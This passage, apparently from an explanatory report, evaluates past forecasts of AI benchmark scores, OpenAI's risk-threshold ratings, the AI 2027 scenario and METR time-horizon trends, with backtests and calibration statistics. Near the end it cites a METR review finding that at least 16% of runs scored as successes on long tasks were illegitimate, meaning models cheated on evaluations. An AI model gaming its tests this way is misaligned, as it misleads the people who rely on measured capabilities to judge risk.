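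On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would reveal strong hacking abilities. Forecasting a published score requires predicting both what the model can do and whether anyone will test it and report the result. The recorded RE-Bench score, by contrast, may understate what the best models could do. It came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better.

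The survey also covered danger thresholds, so it comes closest to testing the forecasts that safety policies need. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI rated four kinds of risk from low to critical, and respondents predicted whether each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Risk | Threshold | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | crossed | 0.16 |
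| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | crossed | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | crossed | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | none |

The average score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, about what someone would get by always answering 50%. Most of the error came from the biological forecast. A model could reach the high level by helping an expert invent a new kind of threat or by helping people with only basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that inventing a new threat would be hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also underestimated how much models would help beginners. Epoch AI cites a separate study in which experienced forecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

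These questions resolved on OpenAI's ratings, and OpenAI raised the biological rating as a precaution, so a forecaster could have judged the models correctly and still gotten the answer wrong. The persuasion question has no score because OpenAI dropped that category. Scorers can safely leave out such a question only if the company dropped the category for some reason other than an approaching crossing.

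### The benchmark predictions in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI within a few years. In the scenario, AI reaches a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, pointed out in August that the best score was only 75%. The best score was still below 81% at the end of the year, so the crossing was at least four months late.

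The same thread compares GPT-5 with the scenario's chart of 80% time horizons. The chart showed four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026, 1.8 doublings short of four hours. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that progress did seem slower than in *AI 2027* and that it was reasonable to judge the group by the chart. But the chart simplified the group's original model, and Lifland argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict that model's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

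By November 2026, the *AI 2027* scenario looked too slow by another measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, places this speedup several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive reading of METR's result implies much shorter timelines than *AI 2027* projected.

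If longer time horizons speed up research, a delay in reaching them should have delayed the research too. It apparently didn't, which suggests that the scenario was wrong about how test scores relate to their effects. However, METR's factor of two is uncertain enough to shift the comparison by months.

The investor Ramez Naam makes the opposite criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work, which are only about 16 and 9 minutes. The scenario's horizons are 111 and 114 times as long. Most of this gap comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and real work, rather than from the scenario's forecast of progress on benchmarks. Horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones, so those in *AI 2027* are only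 about three times as long as the benchmark estimates. That is roughly one and a half doublings, or five to six months at the current rate.

### A backtest from March 2025

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the data available at some past date and compares its predictions with what happened next. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives two doubling times for the horizon, 212 days for the trend since 2019 and 104 days for models from 2024 alone. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes, and projects later horizons at both rates.

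| Level | Predicted at 212 days per doubling | Predicted at 104 days per doubling | First model measured above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | September 2025 | June 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
| 4 hours | April 2026 | September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 |
| 8 hours | November 2026 | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| 40 hours | April 2028 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, by November 2026 |

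The long-run trend predicted the two-hour crossing almost two months too late, the eight-hour crossing nearly ten months too late and the 40-hour crossing about 17 months too late. The error grew for more distant thresholds, as it does when a forecast assumes the wrong growth rate. The projected date for 1.5 °C of warming moved earlier in a similar way after 2015. The short trend's predictions were always too early, by at most three months.

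METR's 95% interval for the long-run doubling time was 171 to 249 days. Even with a doubling time of 171 days, all four predicted dates fall after the actual crossings, because the interval did not account for a change in the rate.

Nobody could be sure in 2025 that the faster rate was right. It came from only six models, and in July METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) still described the acceleration as a possibility. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The 2024 estimate is almost twice METR's figure for that year. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a doubling time of 135 days gives eight hours in April 2026, which is two months late, and 40 hours in February 2027, which is at least three months late.

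Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments that models might reach eight hours by August 2025, but they took six months longer. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* had instead expected models to fall behind even the slower trend before reaching tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours well ahead of that trend.

A forecaster who couldn't choose between METR's two rates could have weighted them equally. The next table shows the scores for each rate alone and for the equal mix on whether a model would pass eight hours within a year of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. All three forecasts use the first-passage formula with the volatility of 0.6 assumed in earlier examples.

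| Forecast | Probability | Log score (it happened) | Log score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days per doubling | 2% | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 104 days per doubling | 82% | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Half of each | 42% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The mixture does worse than whichever trend turns out to be right, but it avoids the very large penalty. It would also have been far more useful to someone deciding in early 2025 whether to start work on a safeguard that takes a year to build, since a 42% chance is much harder to ignore than a 2% chance.

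The recorded outcomes are uncertain too. On version 1.1 of METR's suite, o3's time horizon passed two hours in April 2025, earlier than either trend predicted. Cheating could also make some crossings look earlier than they were. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR review that found at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

### How few independent tests there are

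The long-run trend missed four crossings in the backtest, but these amount to one error because they all resulted from the same change in the rate. Surveys that cover many benchmarks have the same problem, since one strong model raises the scores on all of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability.

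If the errors of $n$ forecasts have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks count as 1.7 independent tests. A hundred benchmarks would count as fewer than two, so adding questions about the same year hardly helps. Forecasts for different years help more, but benchmark forecasters have only a few years of results.

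Even ten independent crossings would be a weak test of a forecaster's 80% intervals. If the intervals were perfectly calibrated, there would be an 11% chance that all ten contained the outcome and a 12% chance that six or fewer did. A record of six out of ten could therefore come from a well-calibrated forecaster with bad luck or from an overconfident one.

The forecasters aren't independent of each other either. They all had the same chart to look at. Cotra, who came third among the 421 respondents to the 2025 survey, now works at METR, whose staff gave almost the same forecast for 2026 as she did.

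The successful forecasts also come from a period in which progress kept its pace or sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. In November 2026, horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. The predicted slowdown could still come in 2027, but until one happens, nobody can check how long forecasters would take to notice it.
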